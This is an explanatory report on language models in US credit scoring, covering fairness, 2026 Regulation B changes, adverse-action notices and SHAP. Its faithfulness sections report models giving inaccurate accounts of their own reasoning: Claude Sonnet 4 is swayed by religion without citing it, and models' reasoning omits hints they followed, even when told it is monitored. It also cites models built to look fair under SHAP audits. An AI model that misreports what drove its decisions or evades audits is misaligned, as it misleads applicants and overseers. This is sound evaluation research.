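| Rebalance the training data | Quick to try | Requires fine-tuning |
| Instruct the model to be fair | Impossible | Cheap, but unpredictable |
| Look for a fairer version | Fit many versions and compare AUC and gap | Compare prompts and models, each needing a new test |
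| Test pairs that differ in one detail | Change a column | Change a column, a name or any other wording |

Rebalancing gives each group a more equal share of the training data. Liu and colleagues report that oversampling the smaller group generally made conventional models fairer but didn't reliably help GPT-3.5. On COMPAS, it reduced the forest's gap in favourable predictions from 27 points to 25 and increased the fine-tuned GPT-3.5's from 19 to 21. Undersampling the larger group left the forest's gap at 27 and lowered GPT-3.5's to 15. GPT-3.5's results varied by about 3 points between runs, so its 2-point increase could be noise.

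Conventional models have the clearest advantage when a lender searches for a fairer version. The lender can fit hundreds of boosted-tree models overnight with different columns and settings, then choose one that ranks applicants almost as well as the best but has a smaller gap between groups. With a vendor's language model, the lender has to repeat the search whenever the vendor changes the model.

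Setting a less strict cutoff for the disadvantaged group would close the approval gap for either kind of model. But the lender would be using a protected trait to decide who gets credit, which US law forbids in ordinary lending.

All of these tools depend on measuring the gap between groups. US mortgage lenders collect applicants' race for later analysis. For most other credit, lenders generally may not ask, so they have to estimate race, usually from surnames and addresses. Paired tests don't need this estimate because the tester chooses the name or neighbourhood.

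### What US credit law forbids

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. The CFPB's Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. (Hospitals have separate anti-discrimination rules.)

Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, using a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more. If a lender put race in the prompt and refused more Black applicants as a result, that would clearly be disparate treatment. It would be disparate impact if the lender's model relied on postcodes, with no thought of race, and this led to more refusals for Black applicants.

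For almost 50 years, Regulation B allowed disparate impact claims under what it called the effects test. A practice that disproportionately burdened a protected group could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not meet equally well with less disparity. Lenders using prompted language models would have been vulnerable on the last point, because a random forest is an obvious alternative if it ranks borrowers better and has a smaller gap between groups.

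The CFPB abolished the effects test in a rule published on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the Bureau's reasoning. The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait, which the Bureau reads as referring to the reason for a decision, not its effects. It objects that the old test relied on legislative history instead of the Act's text. It also argues that liability for unequal effects could push lenders to balance racial groups against each other, which might violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

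Disparate treatment remains unlawful. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), lenders also still may not use a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected trait if they designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people because of that trait.

A test of intention is hard to apply to a language model, which can lower a score because of a name without anyone at the lender choosing that result. A refused applicant might argue that a paired test, in which only the name changed, proves different treatment because of race. The lender might answer that it never meant the name to matter. It isn't clear which argument a court would accept, but a lender that had found the gap in its own tests and kept using the model would probably be in a weaker position.

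### The dispute over the new rule

Critics say the CFPB has misread the Act. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, makes this argument in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). The Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims in employment in 1971, and Congress modelled the Act on that approach. Congress has since amended the Act several times without ruling out such claims, and regulators under both parties have accepted them. In 2015, the Supreme Court also allowed them under the Fair Housing Act, partly because of that law's wording and purpose.

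The critics also object to how the CFPB made the rule. The agency gave the public 32 days to comment, received more than 60,000 comments and changed little. Twenty-one state attorneys general opposed the changes to disparate impact. In May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance sued to have the rule struck down but didn't ask the court to suspend it in the meantime.

Greenberg Traurig is unsure whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Applicants can sue lenders directly under the Act, and a 2024 Supreme Court decision means judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. A court could therefore allow a disparate-impact claim even though Regulation B now rejects the theory. A lender that stopped testing for unequal effects in July 2026 could still be sued over decisions it made afterwards.

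Mortgage lenders have a more immediate reason to keep testing, because the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulations in January 2026, but NCLC argues that the claims survive because they rest on the Supreme Court's reading of the statute. Such a claim could use evidence like the neighbourhood gaps that Agarwal and colleagues found.

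For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, state law matters more. New York and Illinois have fair-lending laws that courts and state agencies have applied to disparate impact. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful there. A national card issuer would find it hard to run a separate model for New York, so the stricter states may in practice set the national standard.

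Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies for protected traits, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Such records are also one of the main reasons to use a language model, which can read a job title or a rental history that a scorecard would ignore. Under the amended Regulation B, a lender may use these records even if they burden one group more, as long as it doesn't intend that result, but in New York it might have to show that it needs them.

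## Do the model's stated reasons match what drove the score?

A language model's stated reasons give a rough idea of what drives its scores, but they are too unreliable to trust for an individual applicant or patient. When researchers asked four small models how each feature in three financial datasets affected their predictions, the answers matched the measured effect between 25% and 57% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Explanations from newer and larger models are more informative but still leave out factors that change decisions.

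A self-explanation is the set of reasons a model generates for its own prediction. It is faithful if it names the factors that drove the prediction. Checking this requires a separate measure of each factor's influence, usually SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features.

### Dividing a score between two features

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to share out a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the prediction. Suppose a lender uses a single decision tree that sorts past applicants into three groups:

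| Group | Share of past applicants | Default risk |
|---|---|---|
| Used up to 80% of card limit | 80% | 5% |
| Used more than 80%, oldest account 3 years or more | 16% | 15% |
| Used more than 80%, oldest account under 3 years | 4% | 40% |

The average risk is 8%. The hypothetical applicant from the serialization examples, who has used 88% of the limit and whose oldest account is two years old, gets a risk of 40%. The Shapley value divides the extra 32 percentage points between the two features.

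To do that, it needs the tree's prediction when only one feature is known. With only the card use known, the applicant could be in either of the last two groups, where the average risk is 20%. With only the short history known, the card use could be high or low, so the prediction is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. The credit for each feature depends on which one comes first, and the Shapley value averages over both orders:

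| Order | Points from card use | Points from short history |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 20 − 8 = 12 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Short history first | 40 − 12 = 28 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| **Average** | **20** | **12** |

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the general formula for N features:

φᵢ = (1/N!) × Σ over all orders [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

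S is the set of features that come before feature i in the order, and v is the average prediction when only those features are known. The Shapley value is the only way to divide the whole prediction among the features that meets three conditions. Features that always contribute equally get equal credit, a feature that never changes the prediction gets none, and a feature's value in a sum of models is the sum of its values in each model.

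### From trees to language models

With 21 features, there are about 2.1 million possible sets of known features. For tree models, an algorithm called TreeSHAP avoids evaluating each set separately. When it reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training cases, as in the 12% above. It does this for every tree in the ensemble and adds up the results. Because it needs no sampling, it always returns the same values for the same model and row.

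A language model has no branches to follow, so researchers change the row and ask for a new score. For each loan they explained, AlMarri and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Put the 21 features in a random order.
2. Take a background row that represents typical loans and score it.
3. Replace its values with the applicant's, one at a time in that order, scoring the row after each change. Credit each change in the score to the feature just replaced.
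4. Do this with five background rows and four random orders, and average the results.

Each order takes 22 evaluations, one before any replacement and one after each of the 21. That makes 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls to the language model per applicant, or 110,000 for the 250 applicants they explained. An older method, KernelExplainer, would have needed about 2,205 calls per applicant. (The 440 may be too low. The software's own budget rule allows about 42 evaluations per order, which would make 840 calls.)

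At GPT-6 Sol's launch price, 440 calls with a 1,000-token credit file would cost about 88 cents. A lender could afford that for disputed cases, but the result would be only an estimate. In the two-feature example, a single order would have given card use 12 or 28 points instead of 20, and four orders are very few for 21 features. If the model's scores vary from run to run, the procedure attributes that variation to whichever feature it has just changed.

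The computation required has also limited research. According to *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), an earlier SHAP-based check of self-explanations covered only about 100 samples. Switching to LIME, which is faster but less precise, made it possible to check tens of thousands.

### What SHAP showed about the loan models

The table shows how strongly seven of the 21 features influenced each model's predictions in the LendingClub study, measured by SHAP:

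| Feature | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| Sub-grade | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.062 |
| Annual income | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Length of loan | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
| Interest rate | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.006 | 0.019 |
| Card utilisation | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.018 |

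The top features overlapped considerably across models. Grade or sub-grade ranked first for every model, and annual income was in the top four of the ten features that AlMarri and colleagues tabulate. But LightGBM had learned to use loan length, which Gemma and Qwen barely used.

A higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of full repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in all three language models. LightGBM isn't necessarily wrong, even though the language models' direction seems more sensible. LendingClub based the rate on its own grade, so when LightGBM already has the sub-grade, the rate may mostly add other information, such as when the loan was made.

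When asked whether a feature would affect a loan application positively, negatively or not at all, all three language models called a high debt-to-income ratio harmful. But Gemma's SHAP values rose at high ratios, so a heavier debt burden seemed to make its prediction more favorable. On sub-grade, all three models' answers matched their SHAP values.

This is weak evidence about the explanation that a refused applicant would receive. The question named a feature but described no applicant, so it tested the model's general assessment of that feature. A high debt-to-income ratio could count against applicants on average and still have little to do with one refusal. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Grade, sub-grade and interest rate are closely related, so it is hard to tell which of them affected the score.

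In a follow-up, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, added two datasets, on company bankruptcies and on financial licences in Hong Kong. They classed a feature's effect as positive or negative if its values and its SHAP values had a correlation above 0.1 or below −0.1, and as neutral otherwise. The table shows how often the models' answers agreed with this, averaged over the three datasets:

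| Model | Asked for the direction only | Also asked for a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25% | 29% |

Qwen and Mistral each got the direction wrong for the feature that most influenced their own bankruptcy predictions. The researchers suspect that the models responded to words such as "cash" and "profit" in the feature names. Another possible cause is the wording of the question, which asked what impact the feature would have "on the classification task", with bankruptcy as the positive class. A model that called high profits "positive" may have meant that they are good for the company, so some of the low scores could come from a misunderstanding.

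### Qwen's reasons for 300 patients

Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B the records of 300 admissions to the Boston hospital. About half of the patients had acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Qwen predicted whether each patient had the condition and listed its five most important features, with the direction of each one's effect. The researchers compared this list with the top five features, according to SHAP, for XGBoost, a conventional model. In some tests, they also put XGBoost's list in Qwen's prompt.

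| | No help | XGBoost's list | Four examples | List and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's accuracy | 49% | 52% | 68% | 75% |
| Overlap between the lists | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Same top feature | 2% | 38% | 1% | 82% |
| Same direction for shared features | 60% | 100% | 44% | 100% |

The overlap is the number of shared features divided by the total number of distinct features across both lists. Two lists of five features score 0.11 if they share one feature and 0.67 if they share four. XGBoost's accuracy was 82%.

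The low overlap without help doesn't show that Qwen misreported its reasons. The researchers never measured Qwen's own SHAP values, and a model that relies on different features should give different reasons.

The second column is more informative about faithfulness. With XGBoost's list in the prompt, Qwen named about four of the same five features and almost always agreed on their direction, yet its accuracy rose by only 3 points. Dasula and colleagues call this "shallow adoption", because Qwen repeated the reasons but barely changed its predictions. A doctor who checked only whether the reasons made sense might have trusted predictions that were little better than chance.

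Giving Qwen both the examples and XGBoost's list increased agreement by more than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers conclude that the examples and the list fill different gaps in Qwen's reasoning. But copying could explain much of the agreement, because the prompt contained the same list the researchers used to mark the answers.

Disagreement between the lists may still be a useful warning that Qwen's answer is wrong. The researchers trained a separate model to predict whether Qwen was right, using the disagreement and both models' confidence. When Qwen had four examples, this model reached an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's stated confidence alone. Qwen's stated confidence was about 0.94 whether or not its prediction was correct.

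### Is SHAP a fair standard?

A mismatch with SHAP shows that a self-explanation is unfaithful only if SHAP itself is right, and critics have found several problems with it. One involves duplicate columns. Suppose the lender's table contains card utilisation twice, under two names. Using the formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive for this case, the 32 points in the tree example are now divided like this:

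| | One utilisation column | Two utilisation columns |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 20.0 | 8.7 |
| Duplicate column | – | 8.7 |
| Short history | 12.0 | 14.7 |

The prediction is the same, but short history has become the leading reason. These figures assume a version of SHAP that takes correlations between columns into account. The version used for language models replaces each column separately, which avoids this problem but creates impossible rows, such as a loan with the best grade and a 25% interest rate. The explanation then depends partly on how the model responds to those rows. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 demonstration in which researchers built models that discriminated when scoring real applicants but behaved differently on such artificial rows, so the models' SHAP values looked fair.

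*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can give credit to a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction and none to one that matters. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes such errors to the usual choice of v, the function that gives the prediction when only some of a row's features are known, rather than to the Shapley formula itself.

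Conventional models have these problems too, but a lender can follow a row through the trees or read the points on a scorecard. With a language model, the lender has only an estimate from a flawed method. A mismatch between the model's stated reasons and SHAP is a good reason to investigate, but a direct test is more convincing.

### Changing the row and scoring it again

The simplest direct test is to change the factor given as the reason for the score. If the stated reason is the applicant's 88% card utilisation, the lender can change the figure to 30%, leave everything else alone and request a new score. If the score hardly moves, utilisation probably wasn't the main reason. The lender should score each version several times, because the score can change by chance. It should also try changing all the stated factors at once, since an applicant with two serious problems may be refused even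 after one is fixed.

Changing a factor that the model did not mention can reveal omissions in its stated reasons. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this test in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications and seven models. A language model suggested factors that might matter, then rewrote each application with more or less of each factor. The researchers looked for factors that shifted approvals but that the tested model cited in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

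In one pair of applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Neither explanation mentioned religion. In one, the debt-to-income ratio was a decisive problem, while in the other, good credit outweighed the same ratio. Checking the ratio against the file would not have revealed the influence of religion, because the figure was correct both times.

Overall, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often and cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. The 12.4% figure may exaggerate the unfaithfulness. The reported significance level implies that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Many of these changes could have been due to chance, and in those cases Claude had no effect of religion to report.

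The test also found that two Gemma models preferred formal writing and signs of good English but usually did not cite them. Five of the models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points.

Self-explanations do better when the question is whether they help someone predict the model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, mostly on rows about patients, employees and bank customers. Other language models saw a prediction and had to guess what the first model would say about a similar row with one or two features changed. They guessed once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

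gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the rise in accuracy divided by the largest rise possible, so going from 70% to 80% is a gain of 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, with gains of 11% to 37%. But for 5% to 15% of explanations, all five guessing models got the answer wrong.

When the explanation came from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain was still 88% to 95% as large. So these explanations seem to help mainly because they describe how a sensible model would decide. They reveal only a little about the model that wrote them, which is a weakness when a lender wants to know whether its model did something unusual.

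Models are worse at saying what would have changed their answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used tables with only two to four features so that they could score every possible row. They asked seven models to change a row enough to reverse their own prediction. The changes usually worked but were far larger than necessary. When asked to raise a house's predicted value above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 set every feature to its largest value in the dataset 46% of the time.

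When asked for the smallest change that would reverse a prediction, the models usually suggested one that was too small. On the income table, the suggested change reversed the prediction only 36% of the time. An applicant who followed similar advice could raise their income by the suggested amount and be refused again. With a scorecard, the lender can calculate the required change from the points.

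### What written reasoning leaves out

A reasoning model's chain of thought might include influences that a short explanation omits. To test this, researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Chen, Benton and colleagues that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 open models and found an average acknowledgment rate of 70%, ranging from 40% to 90%. The models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79% of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 36%.

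These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, partly because the hints were more explicit. A different way of judging the same reasoning raised the average from 70% to 83%, and one model's score from 68% to 99%.

A lender that reads only the final answer will miss more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both the reasoning and the final answer for words related to the hint. In 55% of the cases where a model followed the hint, these words appeared only in the reasoning. In another 12%, they appeared in neither. The prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to justify it, so a short answer would naturally omit the hint. Asking for reasons might lead models to mention the hint more often.

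Credit files may be harder than these tests, because the influential facts are often indirect. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's views and checked whether their reasoning mentioned a decision to tailor the answer to those views. All 15 mentioned it less often when they had to infer the views from raw material such as emails, and also when the information came from a software tool instead of the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them mention it more often. A lender's model might similarly receive a credit file through a software tool, and a postcode is only indirect evidence of ethnicity. However, the study tested the influence of users' opinions on answers, not risk scoring.

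Even when the reasoning mentions a factor, the text may not show how much it mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's solutions to mathematics problems after each step and had the model finish them 50 times from each point. In one solution, two error-checking steps looked almost the same, but one had no effect on how often the model reached its original answer, while the other raised that rate from 52% to 94%. Language models that read the solutions were poor at spotting which steps mattered.

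A lender could use the same method on a credit decision. With ten steps of reasoning, it would take about 500 calls, slightly more than the SHAP estimate for one applicant. The result would show which steps changed the decision, but the lender would still have to change the columns in the file and score the applicant again to find out which columns were responsible.

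## Can a lender give lawful reasons for refusing credit?

A US lender can give lawful reasons for refusing credit when a scorecard or boosted trees produced the score. When a prompted language model produced it, the lender can easily write a plausible notice but will struggle to show that the notice names the factors behind the score, as the law requires. It is safer to score with a conventional model and use the language model only to word the notice.

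### What the notice must contain

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must explain any adverse action. That includes refusing an application, closing an account or worsening its terms, and declining to raise a credit limit. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B (the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*) requires the lender to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must be in writing and either give the reasons or tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give the notice and reasons orally.

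The reasons must be specific, and they must be the principal ones. It isn't enough to tell applicants that they fell short of the lender's internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. The official commentary (the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*) adds four rules that matter for models:

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- If the lender used a credit scoring system, it may name only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any that was a principal reason.
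- The lender must name the true factor even if its connection with repayment is unclear to the applicant. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

A lender does not have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The commentary also states that a lender that follows it in good faith is protected from civil liability under the Act.

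A sensible but wrong reason therefore breaks the rules just as a vague one does. The first two rules are the hard ones for a language model to meet. A model can output "length of residence" as a reason as well as a scorecard can, but the lender has to know that length of residence actually lowered the score.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate disclosure when a lender bases a refusal even partly on a credit report (U.S. Code's *§ 1681m. Requirements on users of consumer reports*). The lender must disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered that score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. These factors often explain a score the lender bought rather than its own decision, so listing them doesn't satisfy Regulation B. An applicant may correctly receive two different lists, for example one headed by a short credit history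 and the other by heavy card use.

### The withdrawn circulars

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that under these rules lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. In a footnote, it warned that after-the-fact explanation methods, a category that includes SHAP, only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with some models.

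*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says lenders may not tick the nearest item on the CFPB's sample checklist of reasons if it isn't the true reason. For example, if an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender thinks the profession matters because of what it pays. This example applies directly to language models, since their ability to read job titles is one of their main attractions.

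The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. Circular 2023-03 is easy to miss there because it is listed under 2024, the year it appeared in the Federal Register. The circulars were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day. NCLC (2025) notes that the withdrawal notice didn't criticise any particular document. The CFPB objected to issuing guidance in general and left open reissuing some of it.

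The withdrawal did not change the Act, the regulation or the official commentary, which still contains the sentences both circulars relied on. The July 2026 amendments that ended the effects test also left the notice rules in place. Lenders' duties are therefore the same as before, but the CFPB no longer has a published position that complexity does not excuse lenders from them, and it has become less interested in enforcement. State attorneys general, bank regulators and refused applicants can still make that argument, and NCLC expects courts to judge it on its merits.

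### Finding the reasons with a scorecard

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scorecard. In the first, the lender names the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the cut-off.

Suppose that a lender's scorecard gives these points to the hypothetical applicant from the serialization examples:

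| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 15 | 50 | −35 |
| Late payment | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| Age of oldest account | 25 | 40 | −15 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| Income | 35 | 30 | +5 |
| **Total** | **125** | **200** | **−75** |

The principal reasons are card utilisation, the late payment and the age of the oldest account. Together they account for 75 of the 80 points lost. The applicant lost only 5 points on the debt-to-income ratio, so the lender can reasonably leave it out. Income can't be a reason, because the applicant did better on it than the people who narrowly passed.

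The other method uses the average among all applicants, which can change the order. If those averages were 40 points for utilisation and 50 for late payments, the shortfalls would be 25 and 30, and the late payment would come first. The commentary accepts either method, and any other whose results are substantially similar to those of either one.

That last allowance helps lenders that use boosted trees, which have no points to subtract. On a scorecard, if SHAP's background rows are the applicants just above the cut-off, each factor's SHAP value is the applicant's points minus the average for those background applicants, which is exactly the difference in the table. Applying the same calculation to a tree ensemble naturally extends the commentary's method, though SHAP's known weaknesses still apply.

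### Trying the same with a prompted model

Suppose the lender uses a prompted language model instead. In the earlier example, the probabilities of the answer tokens gave this applicant a risk score of 0.20. If the lender refuses everyone above 0.15, it must send the applicant a notice, but it has only the 0.20, with no points for utilisation or anything else.

The lender could ask the model for its reasons, and the answer might well list heavy card use, a late payment and a short credit history, as the scorecard did. Anyone would expect those reasons from this file, so they reveal little about what moved this model's score. Some stated reasons have no basis in the file. In the neighbourhood audit, for example, Llama Open Finance's explanations often cited a credit history that its prompt didn't contain. A lender that copied such a reason into a notice would name a factor that the system never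 scored.

Omissions are harder to spot. Claude Sonnet 4 seldom cited religion when its decision changed with the applicant's religion. If such a factor was a principal reason, leaving it out of the notice breaks the rule against omissions, but including it would admit unlawful discrimination, since the amended commentary treats different treatment on a prohibited basis as illegal "whether or not it results from a conscious intent to discriminate". Circular 2022-03 cites a court's view that the duty to explain exists partly to discourage lenders from making decisions they couldn't defend in writing.

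A better approach is to measure the factors. The lender can replace one value at a time with a typical value from applicants just above the cut-off, and score the file again. This is as close as a prompted model gets to the commentary's first method. The scores below are invented to show what can go wrong:

| Value replaced | Score, first run | Score, second run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.21 |
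| Card utilisation | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Late payment | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Age of oldest account | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Income | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Utilisation and the late payment are the first and second reasons in both runs. The third is the debt-to-income ratio in the first run and the age of the oldest account in the second. Averaging many runs, or running a fixed model on the lender's own machines, would make the order stable. But the order could still depend on the wording of the prompt, and changing one value at a time can miss factors that matter only in combination. SHAP handles combinations better, but it gives only an estimate for a language model.

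Some influences on a score can't appear in a notice. If the lender scores several applicants in one prompt, the other applicants may affect each person's score, and nothing in that person's own record would explain the effect.

A prompted model isn't automatically unlawful. The commentary doesn't prescribe a method, and a lender that repeatedly tested a short list of factors on a fixed model could defend the top one or two reasons fairly well. However, the lender would struggle to show that its results were "substantially similar" to those of the listed methods, because the model has no points to compare them with. It would have to defend the accuracy of its notices without the protection of following the commentary.

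### Is a prompted model a scoring system?

Regulation B also sorts methods of evaluating applicants into two classes, and the class determines how a lender may use age. Under the CFPB's definitions in section 1002.2, a credit scoring system evaluates applicants "mechanically", based on their key attributes. A prompted model arguably does that. But to qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", a system must also meet four conditions. A language model would probably fare as follows:

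| Condition | Prompted without examples | Fine-tuned on past applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data comparing creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period | No, based on general text | Yes |
| Developed to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests | No, developed for general use | Yes |
| Developed and validated by accepted statistical methods | Only the validation is possible | Possible |
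| Revalidated periodically | Possible | Possible |

Any system that fails these conditions is a "judgmental system". The CFPB confirms this reading in its commentary, and the Federal Reserve (2010) explained the rule the same way in testimony. A zero-shot model therefore belongs in the same class as a loan officer's opinion, even though no person exercises judgement.

Whether intermediate designs qualify is less clear. There is a good case that a logistic regression fitted to a language model's embeddings does, because it learns its weights from past applicants. Platt scaling a zero-shot score fits only two parameters to the lender's outcomes, which may not be enough. A lender may buy a system from someone else, but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them. If the system fails that validation, it becomes a judgmental system for that lender.

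A qualifying system may use age as a predictor if applicants aged 62 or over score at least as well for age as the most favoured younger group. A judgmental system may use age only to assess some other "pertinent element of creditworthiness", and only case by case (CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*). For example, a loan officer may consider how soon an applicant will retire when judging whether their income will last for the whole loan, but may not refuse someone for being 60. The same limit applies when a judgmental system considers income from public assistance.

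A lender can put this limit in a prompt, but it has no good way to check that the model's output complies. In the mortgage audit by Bowen and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo made less favourable recommendations for older applicants, so the simplest solution is to leave age out of the prompt. Anyone can read the points for each age band on a scorecard, but even a fine-tuned model that qualifies as a scoring system would need repeated tests with the applicant's age changed.

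Some of the published experiments would be illegal as lending practice in the United States. Datta and Prahallad gave Claude each client's sex, marital status and age. A US lender may not use sex or marital status to predict default with any kind of model. A model trained on general text could also easily break narrower prohibitions. For instance, a lender may not penalize an applicant because their only earnings come from a part-time job.

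The system's classification matters less for the notice, because the general rule requires the principal reasons and an accurate description of them either way. For a judgmental system, the reasons must also relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". A lender would have only a weak argument that any weakness in the file will do as a reason because a language model reviews the whole file.

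When a lender combines a scorecard with judgmental review, the reasons for refusing an applicant who fails at the scoring stage must come from the scorecard. If the score falls in a grey band and the review then leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from both the scorecard and the review. A lender that sends only its borderline applicants to a language model would therefore need to explain the model's part in each of those refusals. This would be especially awkward for the hybrid in which Claude read the random forest's probability, because that probability may be the main reason for a refusal, but a notice citing a low score from the forest would not be specific enough.

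### Letting the language model write only the letter

The alternative is to have a conventional model calculate the score, have ordinary code pick the reasons, and give the language model the finished list to put into words. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the central step of this arrangement in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*. They fitted a logistic regression and an XGBoost model to LendingClub loans with 24 features, then ranked the features by their influence on each prediction, using the weight times the feature's value for the logistic regression and SHAP for XGBoost.

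They then gave the rankings for 500 loans to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked the models to return each ranking as a list. The 3,000 outputs contained one error, in which Claude changed a count of delinquencies in the past two years to a count for the past two months. Every other output listed all the features in the right order.

US card issuers left more than 80 million applications unapproved in 2024, so even one error in 3,000 would mean about 27,000 faulty lists a year. But a few lines of code can catch such mistakes by comparing each list with the original.

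Without the ranking, the same models did badly. Geng and colleagues gave them the borrower's data, the predicted probability and the loan's actual outcome, and asked for the four most important features. The table shows the average share of the true top four that they named:

| Model explained | Language model | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 |
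| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| XGBoost | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Picking four of the 24 features at random would score 0.17 on average. Without examples, no language model did much better than that, and three of the six results were clearly worse.

The logistic regression results may understate how well the language models did. Unless the columns were centred first, multiplying a weight by a value measures a feature's distance from zero rather than from the average borrower. A feature with a large value for everyone can then top the ranking without distinguishing one borrower from another, and no sensible reader of the file would pick it. The XGBoost results don't have this problem, but they are still poor. Two examples helped more with logistic regression than with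 XGBoost, probably because logistic regression's rankings vary little between borrowers, so a language model can copy much of the answer from the examples.

These explanations were of another model's score, not the language model's own. The low overlap means that a lender can't give a language model an XGBoost score and a credit file and expect it to identify the reasons for the score.

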